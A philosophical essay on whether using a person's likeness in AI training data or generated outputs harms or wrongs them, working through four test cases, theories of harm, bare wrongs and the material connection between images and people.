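# Does using a person's likeness in AI training data or outputs harm that person?

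## The question and four test cases

Generative models are computer programs that learn patterns from large collections of images, recordings or text, called training data, and produce new items of the same kind, called outputs. Many of the pictures and recordings in training data are of real people, most of whom have never heard of the model, and some outputs resemble real people closely enough to pass for them. In April 2023 a song with software imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd drew over fifteen million views on social media. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) recounts that neither singer knew of the song before its release. Some uses are welcome. Randy Travis, an American musician whose speech has been limited since a stroke, used generative software to release his first new song in over a decade.

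A person's likeness is the set of features by which others can recognise them, mainly their face, body and voice. An output is identifiable when a viewer, listener or matching system can link it to one particular person, called the depicted person. Most public argument about likeness and AI concerns fakes that spread or deceive someone. Outside the creative industries, the Copyright Office sorts the harms it found into sexual imagery, fraud and political falsehood. Its examples include a gang that imitated a company's chief executive and staff to steal $25.6 million. Such a scheme clearly has victims. It is less clear whether using a likeness harms the depicted person when the fake stays on one person's computer, or when everyone who encounters it knows it is synthetic. If it does not harm them, can it still wrong them?

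### Collection, training, creation, distribution

Using someone's likeness in AI usually involves four acts, though people often speak of it as one. Different parties carry them out, sometimes years apart.

Collection means gathering pictures and recordings into training data. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) traced how images reached CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, copies much of the web, and the dataset's curators took image links and their accompanying text from copies it made between 2014 and 2022. They downloaded and filtered the images, then published a table of links instead of the pictures. Anyone who wants the dataset runs a script that downloads every picture again from the web. The script blurs faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring tool misses at least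 100 million images of real faces. They also distinguish the person in a picture from whoever uploaded it, which may be a school or a photographer's employer. The person pictured may therefore never have chosen to appear online.

Next, in training, a developer runs a procedure over the data that adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it produces. The finished model is not a collection of stored photographs, but it can sometimes retain an item so closely that a user can extract a near copy. Engineers call this memorisation. Creation happens when the model returns an output in response to a user's request. Distribution happens when somebody shows, sends, sells or publishes that output.

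*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a dissertation on machine learning, divides the process more finely, into eight stages that include the making of the original works and the deployment of the finished system. The stages form a loop, since outputs can go back into training data. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the process to show where companies and users make choices with legal consequences.

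Four stages are enough for a question about likeness, because the depicted person's possible complaint changes at each. They may object that someone collected their picture without asking, built a product from it, made an image of them, or showed that image to other people. A person could have any one of these complaints without the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest. The Copyright Office recommends a new federal law on fakes of real people that would impose liability for distribution but not for creation alone, because purely personal use "would ordinarily be innocuous". That judgement is contested for some kinds of image.

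### Three ways into an output

*Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) expresses image generation as *x* = *G*(*z*, *c*; *θ*), where *x* is the image, *G* is the model, *z* is the random noise it starts from, *c* is the user's guidance, such as a written description, and *θ* is the model's parameters. A likeness can enter through *θ* or through *c*.

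A person's likeness can enter the model's parameters *θ* through general training data, when the developer's original data contains enough pictures of them for the model to reproduce their likeness on request. This mostly happens to famous people. In *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) asked the newly released image model Stable Diffusion for a portrait of himself. Plenty of photographs of him were online, but not enough for the model to produce a resemblance. It reproduced Charlize Theron perfectly, but not Danny DeVito. Having photos in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can reproduce someone's face.

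A user can also change *θ* afterwards by training the model further on pictures of one person. Wei and colleagues put the usual number of pictures at three to five. Baio used thirty, spent about twenty minutes and forty cents, and got recognisable portraits of the same face as a Viking and as a Greek statue. Google had announced the technique in August 2022 but withheld the code because its researchers feared that malicious users would use it to mislead people. Eleven days after the announcement, an engineer at Amazon's cloud company published a working version, and people no longer had to be famous to have their likeness reproduced.

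The remaining way does not change *θ*. The user supplies a reference photo or recording with the request, as part of *c*, and the model reproduces the face or voice in the output. *FaceSnap* (2026) describes a system that makes portraits of a person from a single reference image with no further training. Consumer products now accept pictures in this way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers a model that edits images its users provide. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing fakes of real people, and describes checks on both input and output images.

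Through the reference route, a model can produce a convincing picture of someone who appears nowhere in its training data, provided the user has one photo of them. Deleting a person's pictures from every dataset would not prevent this, so an objection to being in the training data needs grounds beyond the danger of fakes. An output can also resemble an unknown individual purely by chance, without any of these routes, as the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned the Copyright Office.

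### Cases A to D

In Case A, someone posts a holiday photo on a small personal blog, and a crawler copies it into a training set with billions of others. The model trained on it never produces anything recognisable as the person in the photo.

Collection of this kind is common. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reports 190 photos of Australian children in LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images that developers have used to train popular image models. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch had reviewed fewer than 0.0001 per cent of the entries, or under 6,000, and many of the photos had previously had few viewers. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, confirmed the finding, promised to remove the pictures, and disputed that models could reproduce them verbatim. In September 2024 Human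 Rights Watch (2024) reported that LAION had removed some children's photos. Much of the organisation's complaint concerns what might happen later, if models leak private pictures or people make fakes with them. Case A stipulates that neither happens, to test whether any complaint remains.

In Case B, the sexual fake, someone makes a sexual image of an adult acquaintance without that person's consent. Sexual imagery of a real person that is made or altered by software without consent is called synthetic intimate imagery, and making it only for oneself is a form of private creation. The acquaintance can never find out about the image, and nobody but the maker can ever see it. The philosopher Carl Öhman set these conditions in 2020 to isolate what, if anything, is wrong with the act of making the image. He gave the example of an app that only one person could ever use when Malbas interviewed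 him for *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2019).

No real case is certain to meet Öhman's conditions. Phones go missing and accounts get hacked, so even a maker who means to keep an image private exposes the depicted person to the risk that it will leak. Case B sets that risk at zero. This is unrealistic but useful, because any remaining objection cannot rest on the risk.

In Case C, a company sells narration by a synthetic voice, openly labeled as such, that sounds like a particular working voice actor. The closest real case is the suit that the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage brought against Lovo, a company that sold computer-generated narration at a fraction of the usual price and advertised how closely its cloned voices matched the originals. Tushnet (2025) explains in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* that a federal court in New York dismissed part of the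 suit in July 2025. The court let the actors go on with claims for breach of contract, for breach of consumer protection law and under the state's right of publicity (ROP), which lets people control the use of their name, image or voice, mostly in commerce. Unlike the suit, Case C leaves open whether the company trained on the actor's recordings or the match is an accident.

In Case D, a model makes pictures in the style of a living illustrator, and users publish them with no name attached. This involves no likeness under the definition above, because a drawing style is not a face, body or voice. The case belongs here because artists often describe having their style imitated in the terms people use about their own faces.

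Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles, did so in 2022. Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of Mengert's illustrations and published the model with Mengert's name as the prompt word for the style. Mengert told Baio that it felt "invasive" and objected most to the use of the name. Mengert would have refused permission, and for some pictures could not have given it, because clients such as Disney owned them. When Baio passed this on, Kalu renamed the model and added a note that Mengert was not affiliated with it. The renamed model is almost exactly case D, because Mengert's name was gone but the 32 illustrations still shaped every picture the model made.

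Institutions differ in how they treat style. In 2025, OpenAI set its image generator to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*. The Copyright Office acknowledged artists' concerns but left style out of the law it recommended.

| Case | Where the person comes in | Does anyone distribute an output that resembles the person or their work? | Does anyone deceive an audience? |
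|---|---|---|---|
| A. Holiday photo | Training data only | No | No |
| B. Private sexual fake | Face or body in an output | No | No |
| C. Labelled synthetic narrator | Voice in an output | Yes | No |
| D. Unnamed imitation of style | Manner of drawing in an output | Yes | No |

The last column deliberately contains no "yes". If fakes do harm only by fooling people, none of the four cases has a victim. The broadcaster NPR proposed a similar limit to the Copyright Office, under which only those who intend to deceive would be liable. The Office declined the proposal because someone can use a fake to ridicule a person, or to profit from a performer's voice, without trying to fool anybody. The cases assume that labels work, but in practice a listener who misses the label in case C may well take the narrator for the actor.

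### Harm, wrong and legal injury

A harm is a setback to a person's interests that leaves them worse off. A wrong is a violation of what one person owes another, whether or not it leaves the second person worse off. A legal injury is a loss or violation for which a court in a given place will hear a claim.

Harm and wrong can occur separately in everyday life. A stranger who walks across a field at night and leaves no trace wrongs the owner but leaves them no worse off. Philosophers call this a bare wrong, one that sets back no other interest of the person wronged. A new bakery that draws away half of an older bakery's customers harms the older bakery's owner but wrongs nobody. In many legal systems the field's owner can sue and the older bakery's owner cannot, so the right to sue does not depend only on harm.

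The answers about harm and wrongdoing diverge because they depend on different facts. A use harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In case C, that depends on whether the actor loses work, and the loss is the same whether the company copied the actor's recordings or arrived at the voice by accident. Whether the company wronged the actor may well depend on that difference. Wrongdoing can also depend on permission. Stone's *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* summarises the philosopher's argument that anyone who uses a person's likeness in pornography needs that person's permission, even when software generates the content. If Benn is right, the maker in case B wrongs the acquaintance even if the acquaintance never finds out.

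Legal injury depends on what legislators and judges have chosen to protect, and on practical matters with no moral weight. The Copyright Office's proposed right would give the acquaintance in case B no claim, because nobody distributes anything. Texas, however, already makes it a crime to knowingly produce a sexually explicit deepfake video of someone without their effective consent. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo filed for bankruptcy in May 2026 and the judge halted Lehrman and Sage's case. The bankruptcy did not change any harm Lovo had already done to their livelihoods.

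## Harm, wrong and injury without awareness

Someone whose holiday photo ends up in a dataset may never hear of the dataset, and the acquaintance in case B cannot learn of the image at all. Whether an event can harm a person who never finds out about it depends partly on what harm is, and philosophers have several accounts of harm that lead to different answers.

### What counts as harm

The usual test of harm is whether an event leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, formally compares the actual course of events with the closest possible world where the event doesn't happen, which differs only in the ways its absence requires. If *W* is how well a person's life goes on the whole, the harm that an event *e* does them is *W*(without *e*) − *W*(with *e*). A negative result means that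 the event benefits them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the voice actor in case C earned $40,000 last year and would have earned $60,000 this year, but earns $40,000 again because the new work went to the synthetic narrator. The actor has lost $20,000 on the counterfactual account, but nothing on the temporal account, which compares the actor with their own past. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, notes that philosophers seldom take the temporal account seriously, and defends it against the usual counterexamples.

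The counterfactual account has a weakness when more than one company could imitate an actor. Suppose a rival company would have released an equally close imitation on the same day. The actor would have lost the work anyway, so the account implies that the company in case C did no harm, although it was the one that took the work. Philosophers call this preemption, and any of several companies selling similar software could use it as a defence. The philosopher Adam Wingårdh, who opposes counterfactual accounts on other grounds, nevertheless holds that they are still dominant and that objections from special cases have limited force against them (LSE, *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, 2026).

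Any comparison needs a measure of what makes a life go better or worse, and Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* bases one on interests. A person has an interest in something when they have a stake in it, so that they gain or lose by how it turns out, and other people harm them by thwarting that interest. Welfare interests are in things that people need whatever else they want, such as health and enough money, and people have them even in things they don't want. Ulterior interests are in longer-range goals, such as writing a book or raising a family, and they depend on deep and stable wants. A football fan with no money on the match may long for a win but usually has no stake in it, so a defeat disappoints the fan without harming them.

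This restriction makes it harder for the person in the photo in case A to claim harm. Somebody who has never heard of training data has no settled want about it, and brief annoyance on learning of it would not give them an interest in staying out. On Feinberg's account, they would have to connect their complaint of harm to something in which people already have a stake, such as safety or reputation.

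Other philosophers drop the comparison. Rabenberg's *Harm* quotes Seana Shiffrin, for whom a harm is a condition so alien to a person that it opens "a severe gulf between it and one's will". On Elizabeth Harman's related view, causing someone pain or bodily damage harms them even if the alternative would have been no better for them. Such accounts avoid the trouble with preemption because harm depends on whether the person is in a bad state, not on what would have happened otherwise. They also deal more easily with mixed cases, in which someone harms a person while benefiting them. Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) defends the comparison against five objections, one of which is that it makes such cases hard to explain. A cloned voice that made an obscure actor rich, but that the actor could not bear to hear, might be one.

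On Shiffrin's account, whether an image that only its maker sees harms the person depicted depends on what that person's "condition" includes. If it includes how others have depicted them, a sexual fake could put them in a state violently at odds with their will without their knowing. If it covers only their body, mind and circumstances, the fake leaves their condition unchanged.

### The sceptic's argument

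A sceptic can argue that something harms a person only if it sets back one of their interests, and that a use of someone's likeness sets back none of their interests if nobody else sees it and they never learn of it. On this argument, such a use does not harm them.

Shiffrin and Harman would reject the opening claim, since on their accounts a bad condition is enough for harm, even without a setback. But their accounts do little to show that an unseen use harms the depicted person. Pain and injury are as hard to find in such a use as a loss is, and there is a gulf between the person's condition and their will only on the doubtful reading of "condition". So whether the argument succeeds depends on whether unseen uses set back any interest.

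Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues against the view that what you don't know can't hurt you. Taken literally, it implies that a man suffers no misfortune when his friends betray him, mock him behind his back and despise him while being polite to his face, as long as he never feels the effects. Nagel thinks this gets the explanation backwards. People who discover a betrayal suffer because they already regard betrayal as bad for them. If the suffering were the only bad thing about betrayal, they would have nothing to be upset about when they discovered it.

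Nagel also describes an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental state of a contented infant. A custodian meets all of this person's remaining wants, and the person does not mind. Most of us would still call the injury a severe misfortune, above all for that person. Contentment therefore does not determine how well someone's life is going.

Feinberg reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing the fulfilment of a want from its satisfaction. A want is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about. Satisfaction is the pleasant feeling that normally follows when the person believes it has come about. Either can occur without the other, and Feinberg holds that people mostly care about fulfilment. In one of his examples, a man spends thirty years building an institution, which collapses in disgrace a month before his death. His friends hide the news and he dies happy, but Feinberg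 thinks it hardly controversial that the collapse harmed him. In another, a libel spreads among hundreds of strangers in a remote part of the country, and they scorn someone who never hears of it.

The sceptic's best reply is the experience requirement, the principle that something can make a person's life worse for them only if it affects their experience. Its defenders can explain away the reaction to Nagel's betrayed man. Betrayals usually come out, and even secret ones usually deprive the victim of help, affection or work. People therefore learn to think of betrayal as bad for its victim, and they still think so when a philosopher stipulates that it has none of these effects. If the experience requirement is right, the friends of the institution's founder protected him from harm.

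*Posthumous Repugnancy* (Kultgen 2022) supports that reply by distinguishing being unaware of an event from being unaffected by it. The target of a remote libel may never hear of it but still be affected, for instance by not receiving an invitation. The libel example therefore does not by itself refute the experience requirement. Nagel's example avoids this problem because he stipulates that the man never suffers as a result.

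This distinction separates case C from case B. The actor in case C may never learn that a synthetic narrator exists and may notice only that offers of work have declined. That is harm on the counterfactual account, and it also satisfies the experience requirement. The acquaintance in case B is both unaware and unaffected, so a finding of harm there has to rest on the kind of judgement that Nagel and Feinberg defend.

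Kultgen thinks that judgement has unacceptable results, at least where the dead are concerned. In one hypothetical case, Rosa lives happily to a hundred, and her one unmet desire, a weak one, is that people speak only well of her after her death. Her neighbours start a cult that denounces her every day for thousands of years. If each denunciation harms her a little, the harms eventually outweigh all the good in her life, making it not worth living. Kultgen finds this absurd and concludes that events after death cannot harm a person.

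The same problem of adding up harms arises for unfelt harms to the living. A celebrity might be the subject of a hundred thousand private fakes. If each did a small harm that nobody ever felt, the total could outweigh everything good in a life that the celebrity enjoys and others envy. One answer is that a single desire can be thwarted only once, however many people act against it. Kultgen rejects this because it seems that a desire that one's friends be honest can be thwarted many times. Another answer is to cap the total harm. Someone who believes in unfelt harm has to accept one of these answers or conclude that the celebrity's life is going terribly.

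Even if Nagel and Feinberg are right, many of their examples differ from case B because they involve friends who sneer or strangers who scorn. An interest in reputation needs an audience, and case B has none. Feinberg's nearest example without an audience is a landowner's interest in exclusive possession, which a trespasser invades by taking a single unobserved step inside the gate, but Feinberg concedes that one can doubt whether such interests are rational. Nagel's secretly contemptuous friend is a better model for case B, because the misfortune lies in how one particular person regards another. But that example requires a friendship, or at least some relationship that the contempt spoils, so it would not cover a stranger who made the same image from a photo found online.

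### Unseen watchers

Using a person's likeness in AI without their knowledge raises much the same question as an older philosophical problem, whether it is wrong to watch someone who never finds out. *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (Doyle, 2009) defines perfect voyeurism as covert watching or listening that nobody ever discovers or publicises, and argues that there is nothing wrong with it. Doyle rejects arguments by Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor that it is wrong. Doyle does think voyeurism can do grave harm if it comes to light, and would punish it severely to that extent. Doyle also admits that the intuition against perfect voyeurism is hard to shake.

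Doyle's view has the awkward consequence that two people can make the same choice with the same information, yet one does grave harm and the other does nothing wrong. This would happen if both spied in the same way on the same evening and a barking dog gave one of them away. Nobody can rely on the view's permission for perfect voyeurism, because a would-be voyeur never knows that the watching will stay perfect.

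*What Peeping Tom Did Wrong* (2011) traces the unease about voyeurism to several features, including harmful consequences, deceit and the breach of legal and conventional norms, and calls voyeurism "something of a moral misdemeanor". Some of these features, such as deceit, can be present even if the person watched never finds out.

Not every unseen watcher seems to do wrong, however. Jesper Ryberg gives the example of Mrs Aremac, an old woman whose bad legs keep her from taking part in public life, so she sits at her window and watches the street. *Mrs. Aremac and the Camera* (Lever 2007) sets out Ryberg's argument in order to answer it. Ryberg argues that Mrs Aremac violates nobody's privacy, and that street cameras don't either, because they capture what she sees. Hiding the cameras makes no difference, because people in the street cannot see her behind her third-floor window. He also argues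 that the watcher's motives are irrelevant. If a voyeur and an innocent onlooker see the same thing, either both violate privacy or neither does.

Lever accepts that Mrs Aremac, an old woman who watches the street, does nothing wrong, but denies that the same follows for cameras. Whether someone violates privacy can depend on what they are authorised to do, even when what they see is the same. Reading a diary, for example, is an intrusion only without the owner's permission. A government needs a justification for scrutinising a street that Mrs Aremac does not need, because it has powers over the people there and duties towards them. Lever also notes that Mrs Aremac daydreams and can look without seeing, which a camera does not do. Motive may matter too, because if people would object to a voyeur's scrutiny, the voyeur may violate their privacy when an onlooker with the same view does not.

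Lever's argument fits case A fairly well. A friend who looks at the holiday photo on the blog is like Mrs Aremac, and a crawler that copies it into a permanent collection is more like the camera. But much of the argument rests on the power of the state. A company that trains models has less power over the person in the photo, and the maker in case B may have none. Lever also does not conclude that street cameras violate privacy, because that depends on whether they are necessary to prevent something worse.

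### Wrongs that harm nobody

Doyle concludes that because there is no harm, there is no wrong. This assumes that an act of this kind can be wrong only because of its harms. The standard counterexample is a bare wrong, which wrongs someone without harming them, such as walking across their field without permission and leaving no trace.

John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows society to restrict a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that this principle, read narrowly, fails to account for a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want to prohibit. He replaces it with an idea from Mill's own remark that individuals are sovereign over themselves. On this view, a trespasser wrongs an owner by deciding something that was the owner's to decide, whether or not the trespass causes damage. *Sovereignty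 and Consent* (2023) assesses this line of criticism and points out that defenders of the harm principle often rely on personal sovereignty themselves to determine how the principle applies.

Gardner and Shute (2000) give a graver example than trespass in *The Wrongness of Rape*. They imagine a rape whose victim is unconscious throughout, suffers no injury and never finds out. The rapist tells nobody and dies straight afterwards in an accident that would have happened anyway. They define harm as a change for the worse in someone's life and prospects, which means the rape harms nobody in their sense. Almost everyone would still say that the rapist did wrong.

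Gardner and Shute's argument for treating this unusual case as central resembles Nagel's point about discovery. Victims who know what happened to them reasonably react with humiliation, fear and loss of trust. Those reactions are reasonable only if they respond to something that was already wrong. If the distress were what made the act wrong, victims would have had no good reason to be distressed, and Gardner and Shute regard that suggestion as insulting to victims.

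Nagel, Gardner and Shute all start from the premise that a person can react reasonably to discovering what was done to them, but they draw different conclusions from it. Nagel takes the reasonableness of the reaction as a sign that a misfortune had already befallen the person. Gardner and Shute infer a wrong and resist stretching "harm" to cover it, partly because the idea that an undiscovered rape leaves a woman damaged reminds them of older and uglier views about fallen women. Gardner and Shute's reading is better for likeness. If someone is reasonably angry on discovering a secret use of their likeness, their anger shows that there was something to be angry about, but not that their life had been going worse before they found out.

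That something still needs explaining, since "it violated a right" mostly restates the claim. The philosopher David Owens offers one explanation, which *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick 2026) summarises and extends to synthetic images. Owens separates two kinds of interest. People have some interests regardless of anyone's rights or duties. Being liked is good for you, for example, but others do not wrong you by disliking you. People also have an interest in controlling what others are allowed to do to them, which matters to them for its own sake. Owens calls this an authority interest.

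Kirkpatrick borrows a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which someone promises not to photograph a person and then secretly does so. Nobody finds out, and the photograph does no damage. The promise had given the person a new power, because photographing them would be wrong until they chose to release the photographer from it. The photographer acted as if that power did not exist. Property owners have a similar power over who may enter.

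Violating a person's authority interest does not seem to harm them in itself, though a violated interest sounds like an interest set back. The owner of a field has exactly as much authority over it the morning after a trespass as before, and the crossing was a wrong only because that authority was still in force. The trespass therefore leaves the owner no worse off.

How far this authority extends is a harder question. A promise creates it explicitly, and property law defines its limits. But nobody has made a promise to the person in the holiday photo, and people look at, remember and draw one another's faces all the time without asking. Anyone who holds that using a likeness is a bare wrong must show, without appealing to harm, that people have authority over this use of it.

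Critics also object that a wrong which affects nobody's life cannot matter much. Trespass by moonlight fits this claim, but undiscovered rape is a counterexample because it is among the gravest wrongs there are. The absence of harm therefore cannot be what makes the trespass trivial. Feinberg suggests that a liberal who wants to forbid an interference with someone's freedom that does them only trivial harm may have to rely on the principle that infringing a person's autonomy is seriously wrong in itself.

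The seriousness of a bare wrong seems to depend on what the violated authority covers. A person's authority over their body matters more than their authority over a meadow. Authority over likeness falls somewhere between the two, and its importance probably varies with the image, since a sexual image is much closer to the body than one holiday photo among billions. The critics are right that compensation fits poorly here, because it normally makes up for a loss and there is none. An apology or deletion of the file would make more sense.

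### Whether a risk is a harm

Outside case B, a private file can leak. Suppose someone keeps a sexual fake of a colleague on a laptop and never means to show it to anyone. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a theft, a hack or a careless repair will expose it, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that the file stays hidden for ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so the chance of a leak in that time is about 18 per cent. Deleting the file after three years would cut this to about 6 per cent.

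If 1,000 colleagues were in this position and none of them knew about the file, about 183 would suffer a leak over ten years, which can clearly do serious harm. The other 817 are the hard cases. Their lives would be the same as if no image had existed, so on the counterfactual account they are not harmed.

There is still a case for treating the risk as a harm to all 1,000. If harming people means worsening their prospects, as Gardner and Shute hold, then exposing them to an 18 per cent chance of public humiliation seems to harm them. Each colleague has also lost a safe option, because anyone who stood for public office, for example, would be taking a greater risk than they knew.

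One objection to counting the risk itself as a harm is that a risk that never materialises does not make a person's life go worse. Counting it would also mean that the 183 were harmed twice, by the leak and by the earlier risk of it. And the 18 per cent is only what an outsider with limited information should expect, since someone who knew what would happen to every laptop would put each colleague's chance at either zero or one. A colleague who hears of the file, sleeps badly and pays a firm to watch for leaks is harmed, but by knowing about the risk rather than by the risk itself.

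It is simpler to treat the risk as a reason for caution, and to add that imposing it on people without their agreement can wrong them. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has wronged the other people on the road, even though no one was injured. The same reasoning would justify a rule against keeping such files to protect the 183, without proof that the 817 had lost anything, though the justification is weaker if the probability of harm is lower.

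## What makes an image of a particular person

Someone who makes a sexual fake of a colleague knows whose image it is. But a model can also generate a face that its user never asked for and that a stranger's neighbours would recognise, and it is harder to say whose image that is. Kirkpatrick argues that sexual fakes are wrong because people have authority over how their image is used, but to apply that kind of argument, we first need to know which images are theirs.

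An image can be linked to a person in four ways. It resembles them if it shares their visible features. It derives from them if a photo or other recording of them was used to make it. It is intended to be of them if the maker set out to depict them. Viewers recognise them in it if it makes those viewers think of that one person. A passport photo normally has all four links, so people rarely need to distinguish them.

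Resemblance alone doesn't make an image a picture of a particular person. A sitter resembles a portrait as much as the portrait resembles the sitter, but the sitter is not a picture of the portrait. *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness* (2011) discusses a picture of a Florentine nobleman that happens to look like a viewer's friend. A viewer who sees the friend in it has misread the picture, and the philosophers Richard Wollheim and Robert Hopkins explain the mistake by what the painter intended. That explanation fits photographs less well, since a photo of a crowd can show people the photographer never noticed. Philosophers have argued over whether intentions or causal mechanisms determine the correct reading of a picture (Terrone, 2020, *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*).

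Generated images involve both intention and resemblance, and an image can have one without the other. When Baio asked Stable Diffusion for Danny DeVito, he clearly intended a picture of DeVito, but the face was wrong. The result is a picture of DeVito in the sense that a child's scribble is a picture of the child's mother. Nobody who saw it without the request would connect it with him.

### Benn's two connections

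Benn's argument that sexual images require the depicted person's permission depends on an account of when an image is of someone. *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (Benn 2025) describes two connections between an image and a person. One is identifiability, and the other is a material connection, the physical chain that runs from a person, through the light their body reflects, to the photograph. The term "material connection" comes from Mary Ann Doane and draws on C. S. Peirce's distinction between signs that resemble their objects and signs that have an actual connection with them, as smoke has with fire. To show how much people value the material connection, Benn cites Susan Sontag's view that most of us would prefer a faded and barely legible photograph of Shakespeare to another splendid Holbein painting.

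Benn uses a case from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that looking like someone may not be enough to make something an image of them. An ant crawling across sand happens to trace a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam denies that the ant has depicted Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and has no intention of drawing him. Benn infers that resemblance matters in a fake because the fake comes from photographs of the person it resembles.

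Putnam gives two reasons, however, and one is the ant's lack of intention. Benn discusses intention in a note, leaves open whether it could replace the material connection, and says that sexual images with no photographic source are increasingly rare. Later, Benn says the argument can also explain objections to wholly synthetic images if the maker means a particular person to be identifiable in them. The later remark is more convincing. A user might describe an acquaintance's face to a model, feature by feature, and correct each attempt until the match is good. The user would have supplied no photo of the acquaintance but, unlike the ant, would have meant to depict a particular person.

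The material connection can also hold without identifiability. A photo taken from the neck down, or so blurred that even the person in it cannot tell who it is, is still a photo of that person. Benn argues that editing does not remove this connection, because photographers have always edited. Early photographers combined several negatives into one picture, Victorian studios removed freckles and slimmed waists, and phone apps now apply a filter before the user takes the picture. If a filtered photo is still of its sitter, it is hard to say exactly which edit would change that.

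Benn's reviewers gave two counterexamples. In the first, the photographer is as much a cause of a photograph as the sitter, but hardly anyone would call it a picture of the photographer. In the second, someone leaves a swirled handprint in the wet paint of a fence, and the fence's owner later works the print into a pornographic image. The person who left the print is a cause of that image, yet it seems odd to say that this person had to consent to it.

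Benn concedes that neither case has an answer everyone would accept, but argues that where a material connection exists, a person's claim grows stronger the more the image resembles them. Benn adds that the photographer and the person whose hand made the print could reasonably object to some uses. The photographer's pictures of tidy playrooms might be used as backgrounds for images of child abuse, and a racist terrorist group might adopt the handprint as its symbol. Benn leaves aside whether a purely causal connection can ever require consent.

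The two counterexamples differ more than this reply suggests. The photograph would have been the same if somebody else had pressed the shutter at the same moment, but not if somebody else had been the sitter. It shows the sitter's features and not the photographer's, which is a good reason to deny that it is an image of the photographer. But a different hand would also have left a different print, so the print records its owner much as a photograph records its sitter. If using the print needs no consent, the reason must be that it shows so little of that person. This supports Benn's sliding scale and counts against any rule that a material connection is always enough.

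Benn accepts that the connection between a person's photo and an image made from it may be too weak to require that person's consent, as when a single pixel from the photo sets the skin colour in a sexual image of somebody else. Benn does not say where the limit falls, but notes that without one, everyone whose photos helped to train an image model could object to any pornography made with it. Unless the model has memorised it, one photo among billions usually contributes less to a given output than the pixel does in Benn's example.

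### Lookalikes and doubles

The links separate in different ways for different people who might complain.

| Person who might complain | Resemblance | Derivation | Intention | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger whom a generated face matches by chance | Yes | No | No | By people who know them |
| Real double of a consenting model | Yes | No | No | By people who know them |
| Person whose face a maker puts on a performer's body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
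| The performer whose body it is | Body only | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Person in a cartoon made from their profile photo | Partly | Yes | Yes | By friends |

Suppose a user asks a model for a picture of a woman waiting at a bus stop, and the face it generates could pass for that of a real woman in another city. Suppose also that one generated face in ten million would fool a given person's neighbours, a figure invented for illustration. A service that has produced a billion faces would then have produced about a hundred that could fool this woman's neighbours, nearly all of them sent to users who will never meet anyone she knows. Each face would also match roughly 800 of the eight billion people alive. If resemblance alone required consent, the user would have to find and ask 800 strangers before generating a picture that wasn't meant to show any particular person.

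So the user does not wrong the woman by making the picture, but the picture can still harm her. If an addiction clinic uses it in an advertisement and her employer thinks she is the patient, she may lose her job, just as the actor in case C may lose work to an accidental match. Her moral complaint against the clinic is weak at first, because the clinic could not have known that she existed. Once she sends the clinic a photo of herself, it does know, and it needs a reason to keep running the advertisement. She may also doubt that the match was an accident, because her photos could have been in the training data, and only the developer is likely to have the records that would show whether they were.

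When someone has a real double, there is no doubt about whose face the camera recorded. Benn imagines identical twins, one of whom performs in pornography. The other twin objects that people will believe it was them, and the performer replies that the objector was never in front of the camera. Benn sees force in both positions. The objecting twin may well lose a job over the film, which is a harm by any ordinary standard. But a right to forbid the film would give one twin control over how the other uses their own face, and the same holds for unrelated people who look alike.

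The case is different if a company hires the double because of the resemblance. An advertiser might pay an unknown actor for permission to scan their face, so that a model can generate what looks like a film star's endorsement without using any picture of the star. The advertiser then intends the image to represent the star, and the audience recognizes the star in it. The actor can license their own face but has no right to license the public's association of that face with someone else.

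### A face on another performer's body

Many sexual fakes place one person's face on footage of another person's body. All four links hold for the person whose face is used. The performer in the footage has a less obvious claim. Viewers identify people mainly by face and voice, so few will connect the body with the performer. Anyone who does will believe something true, because the performer did what the footage shows. On this reasoning, the performer's main complaint is that somebody is exploiting their labour without paying for it.

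That reasoning gives too little weight to the performer. A performer who agrees to appear in one film has not agreed to supply the body for a fake of someone who never consented, and could object to that use even if the maker paid. On Benn's account, the footage is still of the performer after the face is removed, as a photo taken from the neck down would be.

Two women, Liao and Wu, brought a similar complaint to the Beijing Internet Court about footage with no sexual content. They had modelled in short videos on traditional Chinese style. The operator of a face-swapping app replaced their faces with other people's and offered the altered videos as templates into which paying users could insert their own faces. Global Times' *Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information* (2024) reported that on 20 June 2024 the court rejected the claim that the operator had infringed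 the women's portrait rights but found that it had infringed their rights in personal information. China Daily reported compensation of 3,500 yuan, about $482, and called the decision Beijing's first on face-swapping software.

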